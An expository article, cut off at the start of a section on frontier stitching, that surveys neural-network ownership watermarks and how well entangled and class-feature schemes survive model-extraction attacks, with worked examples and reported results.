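# Embedding-based and margin-based ownership watermarks for neural networks: accuracy cost and survival under model extraction

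## What is an ownership watermark, and why does copying a model erase the simple ones?

An ownership watermark is a secret, testable behaviour that the owner of a machine-learning model trains or writes into it to recognise copies later. The idea comes from photographs and films, where a logo or hidden pattern shows whose work a file is. On certain inputs, or in some small feature of all its answers, a watermarked model does something that an independently trained model would almost never do. If a rival's product does the same, the owner has evidence of copying.

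Training a good model takes data, labels, computing power and expertise, and many owners recover the cost by selling access through an API (application programming interface). Customers send in inputs, such as photographs, and get back answers, usually for a fee per query, but they never see the model's parameters. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that this open exchange of queries and answers also makes copying possible. In model extraction, a thief sends in many inputs, keeps the answers, and trains a new model on them. The owner's model is called the source model, and the thief's is called the surrogate model, or the copy.

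Blocking extraction is hard because a thief's queries can look just like a customer's, as Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) observe in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, and because rounding the answers or adding noise to them makes the service worse for all paying customers. A watermark is instead meant to help prove the theft afterwards. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes four parties: the owner, the API's customers, a thief among those customers, and a judge who queries the suspect model and decides whether it is a copy. The scheme assumes that the thief puts the copy online, since the judge cannot query a copy that is used only in-house.

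### How a thief trains the copy

The thief can query the API with real images from the same task, public images of any kind, or synthetic images from a second network that the thief trains to produce useful queries. Some APIs return a soft label, which is the full list of class probabilities, and others return only a hard label, which is the top class.

With soft labels the thief uses distillation, which means training one model to match the outputs of another. Write $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the source model gives to class $k$ on input $x$, and $q_k(x)$ for the copy's probability. Over a set $D_s$ of queries, the thief minimises

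$$L_{\text{ext}} = \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s}\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{q_k(x)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. Suppose the source model returns truck 0.90, car 0.08 and ship 0.02 for a photograph, and the half-trained copy returns 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The loss on that photograph is about 0.23, and training lowers it by moving the copy's three probabilities towards the source model's.

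With hard labels, the thief sees only "truck", without the hint that this truck looks a little like a car. The same formula still works if $p$ is 1 for truck and 0 for everything else, and it reduces to $-\log q_{\text{truck}}$, about 0.51 here.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, add a more aggressive setting, in which the thief also has true labels for the queries and minimises

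$$\alpha L_{\text{ext}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{true}}$$

where $L_{\text{true}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the true labels and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The thief pays more for this, since somebody has to label the data. What the thief gets is a correction wherever the source model is wrong, and a watermark usually consists of answers that are wrong on purpose.

Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, repeats a distinction between two kinds of extraction. In fidelity extraction, the thief tries to reproduce the source model exactly, including its mistakes. In task accuracy extraction, the thief only tries to solve the same problem about as well. The owner would prefer that every thief attempt fidelity extraction, but a thief who wants a working product has no reason to care about the mistakes.

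### The trigger set and the tests a watermark must pass

Most early watermarks are backdoors. The owner deliberately trains the network to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs while behaving normally on the rest. Large networks can learn these extra answers because they have more parameters than their task needs. The owner picks some inputs, assigns each an unusual answer, and mixes them into the training data. These input-answer pairs are called the trigger set, and the owner keeps them secret. Owners have used photographs with a word printed across them, digits with a small white square in the corner, abstract paintings, random noise, and ordinary training images with a wrong label.

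To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger inputs and measures the share that get the assigned answers. This share is the watermark success rate. The owner declares a match when the rate passes a threshold.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) list the requirements for a watermark in *SoK*, a systematic study of watermarks for image classifiers. Fidelity, which is unrelated to fidelity extraction, means that marking the model barely hurts its accuracy on the real task. The accuracy cost is the loss in clean accuracy compared with an unmarked model from the same training recipe. Robustness means that copies keep the mark. Integrity means that the ownership test does not flag benign models, those whose makers had no access to the source model. Robustness and integrity are in tension, and Boenisch gives the extreme case of a test that flags every model, which would catch every thief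 but also accuse every honest competitor.

A plain trigger set does well on two of these requirements. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a plain watermark that prints text over images. Clean accuracy fell by 0.73 percentage points, from 90.05% to 89.32%. The source model gave the owner's answer on 100% of the triggers, compared with 0.1% for an unmarked model. They then copied the source model with 50,000 queries. The soft-label copy had 85.94% clean accuracy and a watermark success rate of 1.2%, while the hard-label copy had 81.25% clean accuracy and a watermark success rate of 0%.

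### A watermark that vanishes in a two-input network

Jia and colleagues built an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs are two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The right answer is 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The watermark is a rule that the network must answer 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$, whatever $x_1$ is. No ordinary input has $x_2 = -1$.

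This source model does both jobs:

$$y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 2 - 1\big)$$

$R(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the standard switch inside neural networks. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, and a positive total means the answer 1. For ordinary inputs every $R$ is switched on and the total simplifies:

$$x_1 + 2x_2 - (x_2 + 2) + 2 - 1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

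This is exactly the task. On a trigger, $R(x_2) = R(-1) = 0$ and $R(x_2+2) = R(1) = 1$, so the total is $x_1 - 1 + 2 - 1 = x_1$. When $x_1 > 0$, the total is positive and the network outputs 1, as the owner wanted.

Now a thief queries the model with ordinary inputs and trains a network of the same shape on the answers. Jia and colleagues report the result:

$$y = \sigma\big(0.96R(x_1) + 0.54R(x_2) + 0.54R(x_2) - 1\big)$$

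On ordinary inputs the total is $0.96x_1 + 1.08x_2 - 1$, which is close enough to the original that the copy gets the task wrong on only about 3% of the square of possible inputs. On a trigger both $x_2$ terms become zero, leaving $0.96x_1 - 1$. This is at most $-0.04$, at $x_1 = 1$, where $\sigma$ gives 0.49, so the copy outputs 0 on triggers instead of the 1 the watermark requires.

Even a perfect copy of the task, $\sigma(R(x_1) + R(x_2) - 1)$, would fail on the triggers. Inside the square, $R(x_2+2)$ is always on, so it is linear. The thief can therefore learn only the total slope in each input and the total constant from the answers there, and many networks share those totals. The watermark depends on one unit staying on below zero after another has switched off, which does not affect any answer the thief collects.

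The example also shows that a watermark can be lost in copying even when it shares a neuron with the ordinary task. Jia and colleagues chose the weights so that one neuron takes part in both.

### The same loss in real classifiers

The separation tends to be cruder in trained networks. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, using a 3-by-3-pixel white square as the trigger, and recorded which neurons fired. Marked digits activated different neurons from ordinary ones, and fewer of them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in *DeepTracer*, for a larger image network whose triggers were abstract paintings. Their explanation is that a network with spare capacity can fit the task in one region and the triggers in another, so a thief whose queries resemble the task's data activates only the task's region.

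Jia and colleagues then measured the loss. Their thief is a strong one, who has the training inputs, knows the network's design and knows that a watermark exists, but not what the trigger looks like. A plain trigger watermark gave these success rates, after subtracting the rate at which an unmarked model gives the same answers by accident:

| Task | Source model | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.98% | 0.31% |
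| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 98.76% | 8.96% |
| Spoken words (Speech Commands) | 98.67% | 3.55% |
| Clothing images, deeper network | 75.6% | 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 7.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 8.37% | 8.31% |

The top three rows show the effect of copying clearly, because the plain watermark was almost perfect before extraction and almost gone after it, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. The last two rows show little about copying, because those source models had barely learned the watermark.

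Copying a model can erase its watermark even when the triggers are ordinary images. Kim and colleagues took CIFAR-10 training images out of the normal training data and gave each a random wrong label. Their source model reached 93.10% clean accuracy and 100% accuracy on the trigger set, while the copy reached 90.60% and 0%.

Random guessing among ten classes would match the owner's labels about one time in ten. The copy scored zero because it gave the marked images their true labels, and the owner had chosen false ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the marked images' position in the source model's representation, the vector of activations that a layer produces for an input. The marked images are few and their labels contradict those of the data around them, so training pushes them away from the bulk of the data and leaves them close to a decision boundary. The copy learns from the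 bulk, so it classifies a marked truck like any other truck.

A watermark should survive less well when the thief also trains the copy on true labels, and some evidence supports this. Mei and colleagues designed a watermark to survive extraction, and 99.87% of it carried over to a soft-label copy on CIFAR-10. When they distilled the same kind of source model with true labels mixed in, 73.87% survived. The copy in the second experiment was also a smaller network with a different design, which may explain part of the drop.

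The most recent test, in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026), covers classifiers that turn each input into a vector of 10,000 numbers and compare it with one stored prototype per class. It includes ordinary neural networks for reference. The owner used 50 synthetic triggers with randomly assigned labels, and the thief had only hard labels. On handwritten digits, the original neural network matched all 50 triggers and the extracted copy matched 5, the number expected from guessing among ten classes. Eleven matches would have ruled out chance at the 1% level. Every copy failed the ownership test, in every model family and on all four datasets, although the neural-network copies agreed with their source models on 91% to 99% of ordinary answers.

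In the same paper, when the thief had the neural network's actual parameters and continued training it on fresh data, between 49.7 and 50 of the 50 triggers still matched on average. So the simple watermark works against somebody who steals the file but fails against somebody who only has the API, even though that thief starts with much less. The same pattern appears beyond images and sensor readings. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for neural networks that work on graphs, reran two watermarks under their original set-ups and found that both lost evidence after extraction.

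Simple watermarks sometimes survive copying, depending on the thief's queries. Mei and colleagues could barely find their text-overlay watermark in ordinary copies, but it reached 84.8% in a copy trained on 20 million synthetic queries. That copy was 89.32% accurate, so the theft had succeeded. Yang and colleagues used unrelated images as triggers on Fashion-MNIST. When the attack distorted a few real training images to make more queries, 96.17% of the mark survived with soft labels and 92.66% with hard labels. When the attack used public images, 26.54% and 5.15% survived, respectively.

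The toy network suggests that this happens because synthetic and distorted queries stray outside the ordinary data, and some may fall in the same region as the triggers, though neither team tested this. Results also vary a lot between laboratories. With the same synthetic-query method, type of trigger and dataset, Yang and colleagues found a success rate of 33.07% in a soft-label copy that was only 20.82% accurate. The thief picks the queries, so the owner cannot count on ones that carry the watermark into the copy.

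### Three families built to survive copying

Lukas and colleagues' classification includes watermarks that hide a message in the model's parameters. Checking one requires access to the suspect model's parameters, which a thief who offers only an API will not give. Against extraction, the schemes that matter are those an owner can check by querying the model, and three families of them try to fix the problems with plain triggers.

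| Family | How the signal is tied to the model | What the owner needs for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain trigger (for comparison) | Odd answers learned alongside the task | Trigger set |
| Entangled embeddings | Trigger inputs share the representations of ordinary task data | Trigger set |
| Margin-based | Marked answers hold across a wide neighbourhood of each trigger input | Trigger set |
| Output watermark, altered answers | The API gives false answers to a few queries | Those queries, which become the trigger set |
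| Output watermark, continuous signal | A faint pattern runs through the answers | Secret key and ordinary inputs |

Entangled and margin-based watermarks are also backdoors, in the sense that the owner verifies them with secret inputs and unusual answers. They differ from simpler backdoors in how they tie the signal to the task. Jia and colleagues add a term to the training loss, the soft nearest neighbour loss, that rewards the network for representing triggers and ordinary data similarly. Kim and colleagues train the source model to keep the owner's answer even when a trigger image changes slightly. This widens the margin, which is the distance an input can move before the answer changes. Both groups hope that a thief who copies the task well will have to copy the watermark too.

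Output watermarks put the signal into the API's answers, so the thief trains on it directly. Some of these schemes still use a trigger set. Szyller and colleagues' scheme gives false answers to fewer than 0.5% of queries, chosen with a secret key, and those queries become the trigger set for the customer who sent them. *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu and colleagues, 2022) needs no trigger set because it adds a small wave to the probabilities in every answer. The owner later sends ordinary inputs to the suspect model and uses a secret key to look for a wave of the right frequency in its answers.

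A similar watermark for language models also needs no trigger set. The owner nudges the model towards a secret "green" part of its vocabulary, and a statistical test checks for unusually many green words. This watermark can still be lost when the model is copied. *JudgeStealer* (2026) tested it on a language model and two copies, counting a score above 4 as detection. The source model scored 6.9, and the copies scored about −0.2 and −0.3.

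## How do entangled watermarks tie the ownership signal to the features of the task?

An entangled watermark is meant to make the same neurons handle both triggers and the task. The owner trains the source model to represent trigger inputs and task inputs similarly, an overlap researchers call entanglement. Mei and colleagues note that several schemes designed to resist extraction now use this approach, while trying to keep the watermark unusual enough to identify the owner.

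### How EWE makes its triggers

Jia and colleagues call their scheme Entangled Watermark Embedding, or EWE. The owner first picks a source class (unrelated to the term "source model"), which supplies the images, and a target class, which is the answer the model must give to them. In one example, the owner adds a small white square to images of a 3 and trains the model to answer 5. The two classes should look different, so that a benign model would rarely give the target answer by mistake. The images can also come from another dataset, such as handwritten digits for a model that classifies clothes.

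The position of the pattern matters because a horizontal line near the top of a 1 makes it look like a 7. A benign model would also classify it as a 7, and the owner might accuse an innocent competitor. EWE therefore calculates how strongly each pixel affects the entanglement between the triggers and the target class, and puts the pattern where the effect is largest.

An optional step, which Jia and colleagues used in their main experiments, then adjusts the whole image slightly:

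$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(x)\big)$$

This moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $f$. In most of the adjustments, $f$ is the error of a separate, unmarked model with the target class taken as the correct answer. Raising it makes benign models less likely to predict the target class. In the others, $f$ is the entanglement itself, and raising it gives the later training an easier start.

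### The soft nearest neighbour loss

To train for entanglement, the owner needs a number for how mixed two groups of points are. EWE uses the soft nearest neighbour loss, which Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, studied as a measure of entanglement in labelled data. Pick a point, then draw one of the other points at random as its neighbour, with near points much more likely than distant ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbour comes from the same group, averaged over all the points:

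$$\text{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i} e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}$$

Here $x_i$ is a representation, $y_i$ is the group it belongs to, and $N$ is the number of points. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. At a low temperature, only close neighbours count. In EWE, one group is the triggers and the other is ordinary data from the target class.

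The soft nearest neighbour loss is close to zero when the triggers are far from the task points. For example, take one-dimensional task points at 0 and 0.2 and triggers at 3 and 3.2, with temperature 1. For the task point at 0, the other task point has weight $e^{-0.04} = 0.961$, while the two triggers have weights $e^{-9}$ and $e^{-10.24}$, which sum to 0.00016. The chance of drawing a neighbour from the same group is therefore 0.9998, which gives a loss of 0.00017. The point at 0.2 is slightly nearer the triggers and has a loss of 0.00054. By symmetry, the triggers have the same two losses, so the average is about 0.0004.

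Moving the triggers to 0.1 and 0.3 puts them among the task points. For the task point at 0, the other task point still has weight 0.961, and the triggers now have weights 0.990 and 0.914. The chance of drawing from the same group falls to $0.961/2.865 = 0.335$, and the loss is 1.09. The loss for the point at 0.2 is 1.12, and the average over all four points is about 1.11. If all four points were in the same place, the chance would be one in three and the loss would be $\log 3$, or 1.10.

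A high value therefore means that the groups overlap. EWE subtracts the measure from the ordinary classification loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \kappa\sum_{l}\text{SNNL}_l$$

The sum runs over the layers, each with its own temperature, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of entanglement relative to accuracy. Training minimises $L$, and the soft nearest neighbour loss enters $L$ with a minus sign, so training favours raising it. With one layer and $\kappa = 1$, the separated arrangement subtracts 0.0004 from the total and the mixed arrangement subtracts 1.11, so training pushes the triggers in among the target-class data.

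The classification loss does not directly conflict with this, since the triggers and the target-class images have the same label. The difficulty comes from the unmarked source-class images, which look almost the same as the triggers but must be given a different label.

### Training in interleaved batches

EWE trains on $r$ batches of ordinary data with $\kappa$ set to zero, then on one batch that combines triggers with target-class data, with $\kappa$ above zero. It repeats this cycle until training ends. The owner does not need to tune the temperatures, because gradient descent adjusts them along with the network.

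The owner needs to tune $r$ and $\kappa$. On Fashion-MNIST, extraction could remove the watermark when $r$ was above 3, and accuracy dropped sharply when $r$ was below 1. Raising $\kappa$ strengthened the watermark but lowered accuracy. Source and target classes with similar average images gave stronger watermarks on Fashion-MNIST, because similar data is easier to entangle, but Jia and colleagues found no clear trend for spoken words. With the extra batches, the model trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

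To check that the training works as intended, Jia and colleagues plotted the representations in the second-to-last layer of a digit classifier. Plain watermark training had pushed the triggers into their own cluster, while EWE left them overlapping with the target class. A separate similarity score between triggers and ordinary data also rose with $\kappa$.

### How much of EWE reached the copies

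Jia and colleagues copied their EWE models with the same strong extraction attack they had used against the plain watermark. The success rates in the table again exclude accidental matches, and the ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Task | Source model | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.9% | 65.68% (±10.89) |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 87.83% | 58.1% (±12.95) |
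| Spoken words (Speech Commands) | 96.49% | 41.65% (±22.39) |
| Clothing images, residual network | 94.24% | 24.63% (±17.99) |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.87% | 21.55% (±9.76) |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.74% | 18.74% (±12.3) |

The average watermark success rate in the copies is 38.39%, against 5.77% for the plain watermark on the same tasks. EWE did better on every task, and Jia and colleagues calculate that even its lowest rate would support an ownership claim with just under 100 queries. They measured an average loss of 0.81 percentage points in clean accuracy.

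The results also vary widely for spoken words, where the spread is more than half the size of the average, so some copies kept much less of the watermark than others. On CIFAR-10, most of the weakness was there before any copying, because the source model gave the owner's answer on only about a quarter of the triggers. The copy kept nearly three quarters of that. In the two rows for clothing images, the residual network learned the watermark better than the small network did, but its copy kept less than half as much.

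Jia and colleagues also tested the mechanism by attacking it. Their attacker knew how EWE works, guessed the source and target classes, built similar triggers, and trained the copy with the sign of $\kappa$ reversed to pull the two groups apart. When the guess was right, the watermark success rate fell from 48.81% to 6.34% on Fashion-MNIST and from 41.62% to 0.08% on MNIST. When it was wrong, the rates fell only to 22.82% and 30.14%. So the watermark depends on the overlap, and the owner has to keep the pair of classes secret. With ten classes there are 90 possible source-target pairs, and a thief would have to train a copy for each to try them all.

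### Why residual networks resist entanglement

A residual network is built from blocks, and it adds each block's input directly to the block's output. This shortcut makes very deep networks easier to train, and most modern image classifiers use it.

Jia and colleagues found that deep networks without shortcuts could still entangle the watermark as layers were added, while comparable residual networks could not. Without shortcuts, the early layers can learn features that fit both triggers and target-class images, and the later layers can separate the two where necessary. In a residual network, the shortcuts pass the raw difference between the inputs on to later layers. This difference is large when the trigger is a 1 with a small square in the corner and the target class is 9, because the two share almost no features. The owner can force them together with a larger $\kappa$, but the model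 may then start to confuse ordinary 1s and 9s.

They worked around this by taking the trigger images from another dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10. Entangling these with the target class harms accuracy less, because the model does not need to classify house numbers correctly. The residual-network results in the table use such triggers. EWE also got weaker as the number of classes grew, probably because the representations form more clusters and two arbitrary clusters are harder to merge. Jia and colleagues left scaling to complex tasks as an open problem.

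### Measuring how much entanglement a watermark needs

Jia and colleagues showed that more overlap goes with better survival, but they did not work out how much overlap is enough. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, propose a measure meant to predict whether a watermark will reach a copy. For triggers $X_w$ and ordinary task data $X$, they define

$$\mathcal{RE} = \inf_{l,\,\psi}\left|\frac{\psi(F_l(X_w))\cdot\psi(F_l(X))}{\|\psi(F_l(X_w))\|\,\|\psi(F_l(X))\|}\right|$$

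$F_l$ gives the representations at layer $l$, and $\psi$ turns a set of them into one vector. In the experiments, $\psi$ is the average. With this choice, the fraction is the cosine similarity between the average representation of the triggers and that of the task inputs, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The entanglement is the lowest value over all the layers. For example, if a network has two layers, and the averages are (3, 4) and (4, 3) at one layer and (1, 0) and (1, 5) at the other, the similarities are 0.96 and about 0.20, so the entanglement is about 0.20.

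Xiao and colleagues take the minimum because they think the layer with the least overlap is the bottleneck. Their argument rests on a theorem about a linear model with outputs $y = \theta x$ for a fixed matrix $\theta$. The thief estimates $\theta$ from queries and their outputs $y_{q1}, y_{q2}, \dots$. They prove that if all these outputs are orthogonal to every output on another set of inputs, the estimated model cannot reproduce the outputs on that set.

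The proof is short. The thief's estimate is $\hat\theta = Y_q^{\top}(X_q^{\top})^{-1}$, where $X_q$ and $Y_q$ hold the queries and the answers, and the inverse is a pseudoinverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one). On a new input $x$, the copy therefore outputs

$$\hat y = Y_q^{\top}(X_q^{\top})^{-1}x = \sum_i w_i\,y_{qi}$$

for some weights $w_i$. This is always a weighted sum of answers the thief has already seen. A non-zero vector at right angles to all of those answers cannot be such a sum. If the other set of inputs is the trigger set, the copy cannot learn the watermark.

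Xiao and colleagues use the theorem beyond the cases it covers. It applies only to linear models, and a neural network with switching units can behave differently in different regions, as the two-input network did. It also covers only exact right angles, so it does not predict what share of a watermark survives at a similarity of 0.2 or 0.5. The theorem gives a condition under which copying fails, so a high similarity does not guarantee that copying will succeed.

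In experiments on real networks, Xiao and colleagues measured entanglement for seven existing watermarks and backdoors, including EWE, and found that those with higher entanglement had higher success rates in copied models. For backdoors, the rate dropped sharply when entanglement fell below about 0.3. Even a simple sticker pattern transferred well when its entanglement was high enough, so the triggers' appearance mattered less than how the model represented them. Poursiami and colleagues attribute the complete loss of their watermark in high-dimensional classifiers to triggers in regions almost at right angles to the task data, which the thief's queries never reached.

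### A made-up class as the watermark

In Xiao and colleagues' own scheme, the class-feature watermark, the owner gathers a few hundred examples from several classes outside the model's task and gives them all one label, without adding a pattern to them. For CIFAR-10, the examples were 150 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with the task. For DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia text sorted by topic, they were 300 passages that a language model wrote in the same style about other subjects. The examples make up 0.2% to 0.3% of the training data in most of the experiments.

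The watermark gives ten unrelated kinds of image the same ordinary label. A benign model has no reason to group them, so it should scatter them across different labels. Xiao and colleagues say the owner can check for this scattering with a model trained beforehand, and should use only outside data fairly close to the task, because very distant examples can produce false matches.

The scheme first trains the model on the task and the made-up class together, and then fine-tunes it with two extra losses:

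$$L = L_{\text{Cri}} - \lambda_1 L_{\text{RepS}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{CD}^2}$$

$L_{\text{Cri}}$ keeps the answers on task data close to what they were before fine-tuning, and keeps the made-up class at its assigned label. $L_{\text{RepS}}$ is the cosine similarity from the entanglement measure, summed over the later layers. As in EWE, subtracting this term makes training increase the overlap.

This is easier to satisfy than EWE's requirement. Two groups of points can occupy separate regions even when their averages point in the same direction, but the soft nearest neighbour loss rises only when individual points mix. That may be why the scheme worked on residual networks, which Xiao and colleagues used for all three of their image tasks.

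The other loss keeps the made-up class together during copying. Its examples come from unrelated sources, so copying may shift each of them differently and scatter them. Xiao and colleagues treat the copy as the source model after a small change $\Delta\theta$ in its parameters. The change in output for an input $x$ is then roughly $\phi(x)\Delta\theta$, where $\phi(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Two examples drift apart in proportion to $(\phi(x_j)-\phi(x_i))\Delta\theta$. The thief's queries resemble the task data, so $\Delta\theta$ mostly follows the directions in which task representations vary most. Considering only the last layer, they get

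$$L_{\text{CD}^2} = \frac{1}{N_w^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\big(F_{L-1}(x_j)-F_{L-1}(x_i)\big)V\big|$$

where $N_w$ is the number of watermark examples, $F_{L-1}$ is the representation entering the last layer, and the columns of $V$ are those main directions of variation. The loss is small when the watermark examples differ little along the directions in which copying is likely to move them. The derivation assumes a model with a single output, so for real classifiers Xiao and colleagues calculate $V$ separately for each class. As a check, they compared the main directions of the task data in source models and copies, and in most settings more than 80% of the cosine similarities were above 0.6.

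They then measured what each loss adds on CIFAR-10:

| Extra loss | Entanglement | Copy, owner's label | Copy, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 57.33% | 70.00% |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 73.33% | 77.33% |
| $L_{\text{RepS}}$ | 0.92 | 92.00% | 94.00% |
| $L_{\text{CD}^2}$ | 0.04 | 68.67% | 84.00% |
| Both new losses | 0.75 | 91.33% | 94.00% |

Higher entanglement usually goes with better survival, and the loss that maximises entanglement directly does better than EWE's. The fourth row does not fit the bottleneck argument. Its entanglement is 0.04, close to the right angle at which the linear theorem predicts failure, but the copy still gave the owner's label on more than two thirds of the watermark examples. Xiao and colleagues suggest the watermark survived because it consists of real images, which share features with other real images. An average over many examples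 can also hide overlap between individual examples.

### Checking for a cluster

The last column adds the shares of watermark examples that get either the watermark's label or a second label, which is how Xiao and colleagues verify ownership. They found that when somebody alters a copied model, the made-up class can move to a different label, which they call the deformation label, but tends to move as a group. In one of their CIFAR-10 models, it moved from label 0 to label 3. The deformation label is usually the class whose main direction of variation points most nearly opposite to that of the watermark's label, so the owner can predict it.

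This evidence is easy to collect because the owner only needs the suspect model's top answers. The drawback is more accidental matches, since two labels out of ten would match a fifth of random answers. The unmarked models in the tests scored between 6.67% and 15.39%. If the suspect model also reveals its final-layer outputs, the owner can directly measure how tightly the examples cluster.

The watermark transferred to copies at a high rate before any attempt to remove it. Xiao and colleagues used two extraction methods, ActiveThief and MExMI, that carefully select queries from a large pool. MExMI is also designed to infer which inputs were in the source model's training data.

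| Task | Unmarked model, two labels | MExMI copy, two labels | ActiveThief copy, two labels | Copy, owner's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.00% | 94.00% | 88.00% | 91.20% |
| CIFAR-100 images in 20 broad classes | 6.67% | 85.33% | 81.33% | 82.67% |
| ImageNette (larger photographs, 10 classes) | 11.35% | 86.67% | 83.33% | 82.67% |
| DBpedia (text) | 15.39% | 97.33% | 94.32% | 93.12% |
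| Speech Commands | 8.66% | 95.00% | 94.00% | 92.35% |

On CIFAR-10, copies with a different network design gave similar results. These rates are much higher than EWE's in Jia and colleagues' tests, but the attacks were set up differently. On CIFAR-10, the thief had only 5% of the training images and took the other queries from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The ImageNet classes did not overlap with the watermark's, but both these queries and the watermark extend well beyond the task. In the same tests, a plain watermark that blends a pattern into the images reached about 40% in copies. A thief who sent only CIFAR-10 images might copy less of the made-up class, but Xiao and colleagues did not report that case.

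### Triggers built from the task's own images

The owner can also create overlap through the inputs, by making triggers out of images that a thief is likely to send. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines images from two of the task's classes. In its CIFAR-10 example, the owner takes images of a car and an aeroplane, pastes part of one onto the other in a secret arrangement, and trains the model to label the result "bird".

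The watermark loss has two parts. The first trains the model to answer "bird" on the trigger. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output on the trigger and its outputs on ordinary cars and aeroplanes, which training minimises to keep these outputs similar. The two parts conflict because the model must still rank "bird" highest on the trigger. A standard algorithm for conflicting objectives sets the weights of the two parts automatically during training. Compared with the "bird" loss alone, using both parts raised the watermark success rate from 80.80% to 100% in the source model and from 26.95% to 76.20% in the copy.

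MEA-Defender also adds an evasion loss, which trains the model to output "car" or "aeroplane" for images that mix the same classes in a different way. Without this loss, the model classified 51.68% of such mixtures as "bird", so a thief experimenting with mixed images might notice the watermark. With it, the share fell to 5.32%.

Across five datasets of images, text and speech, copies of ordinary classifiers had an average watermark success rate of 82.84%, ranging from 59.20% to 97.93%. The average was 66.72% in tests that varied the designs of the source model and the copy. Lv and colleagues also watermarked encoders, which are networks that learn representations without labels, and copies of those averaged 84.36%. On CIFAR-10, they report 71.05% for their method and 18.74% for EWE when the copy has the same design as the source model. The EWE figure is identical to the one Jia and colleagues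 published after subtracting accidental matches, so the two methods were probably not tested side by side.

Lv and colleagues report that the entangled watermark does not survive extraction when the API returns only hard labels. They explain that the watermark changes the decision boundary, and that a full list of probabilities carries more information about the boundary than the top class alone. Part of the watermark is also a similarity between whole outputs, which a hard label does not show.

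Yang and colleagues designed DeepTracer partly to close this gap. They take images from four classes, shrink each one to a quarter of its size, and join them into one image, so that more of each original remains visible than after cropping. To choose the classes, the owner computes the average representation of each class in an unmarked model, clusters these averages into four groups, and takes the class nearest the centre of each group. The target label is the class to which the unmarked model assigns the lowest probability for the combined images. Compared with random choices, this raised the success rate in copies from 85.26% to 94.61%.

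The training loss in DeepTracer pulls every output towards the average output of its own class and pushes it away from the averages of the other classes. The triggers have the target label, so their outputs end up close to those of real images of that class. On CIFAR-10, this raised the watermark's success rate in copied models from 82.30% to 94.61%.

After training, the owner simulates the theft by copying the source model. The owner keeps only the triggers that work on both the source model and this practice copy but fail on an unmarked model, then picks the 2,000 that the practice copy answers most confidently. This raised the rate in copies again, from 94.61% to 98.75%. The comparison with other schemes is slightly unequal because it sets DeepTracer's best triggers against ordinary ones, though even the unfiltered rate is high.

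When the thief used public images as queries on CIFAR-10, the copies had a watermark success rate of 98.75% with soft labels and 74.70% with hard labels. Under the same hard-label attack, Yang and colleagues measured 36.17% for MEA-Defender. The hard-label copy was a poor product, with 67.01% accuracy compared with 85.59% for the source model. When the thief distorted a few real training images to make more queries, the watermark success rates were 82.05% with soft labels and 77.10% with hard labels.

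The rates were lower on CIFAR-100 with distorted images, at 37.25% and 31.50%. Those copies classified about 26% and 14% of test images correctly, against about 51% for the source model, so the thief had not copied the task well either. Some of the 100% rates also come from inaccurate copies, including a CIFAR-100 copy with 31.44% accuracy. Accurate hard-label copies would be a more demanding test, but on CIFAR-10 none of the three main attacks produced a hard-label copy with accuracy above 70%.

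## How do margin-based watermarks get a copy to repeat the owner's marked answers?

A decision boundary is the border between two regions of possible inputs to which a classifier gives different answers. Margin-based watermarks work on this boundary rather than on the representations inside the network, as entangled watermarks do. They try to surround each trigger with a region that gets the owner's answer, and to make that region large enough that a thief who copies the boundary will copy the answer too.

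### Frontier stitching

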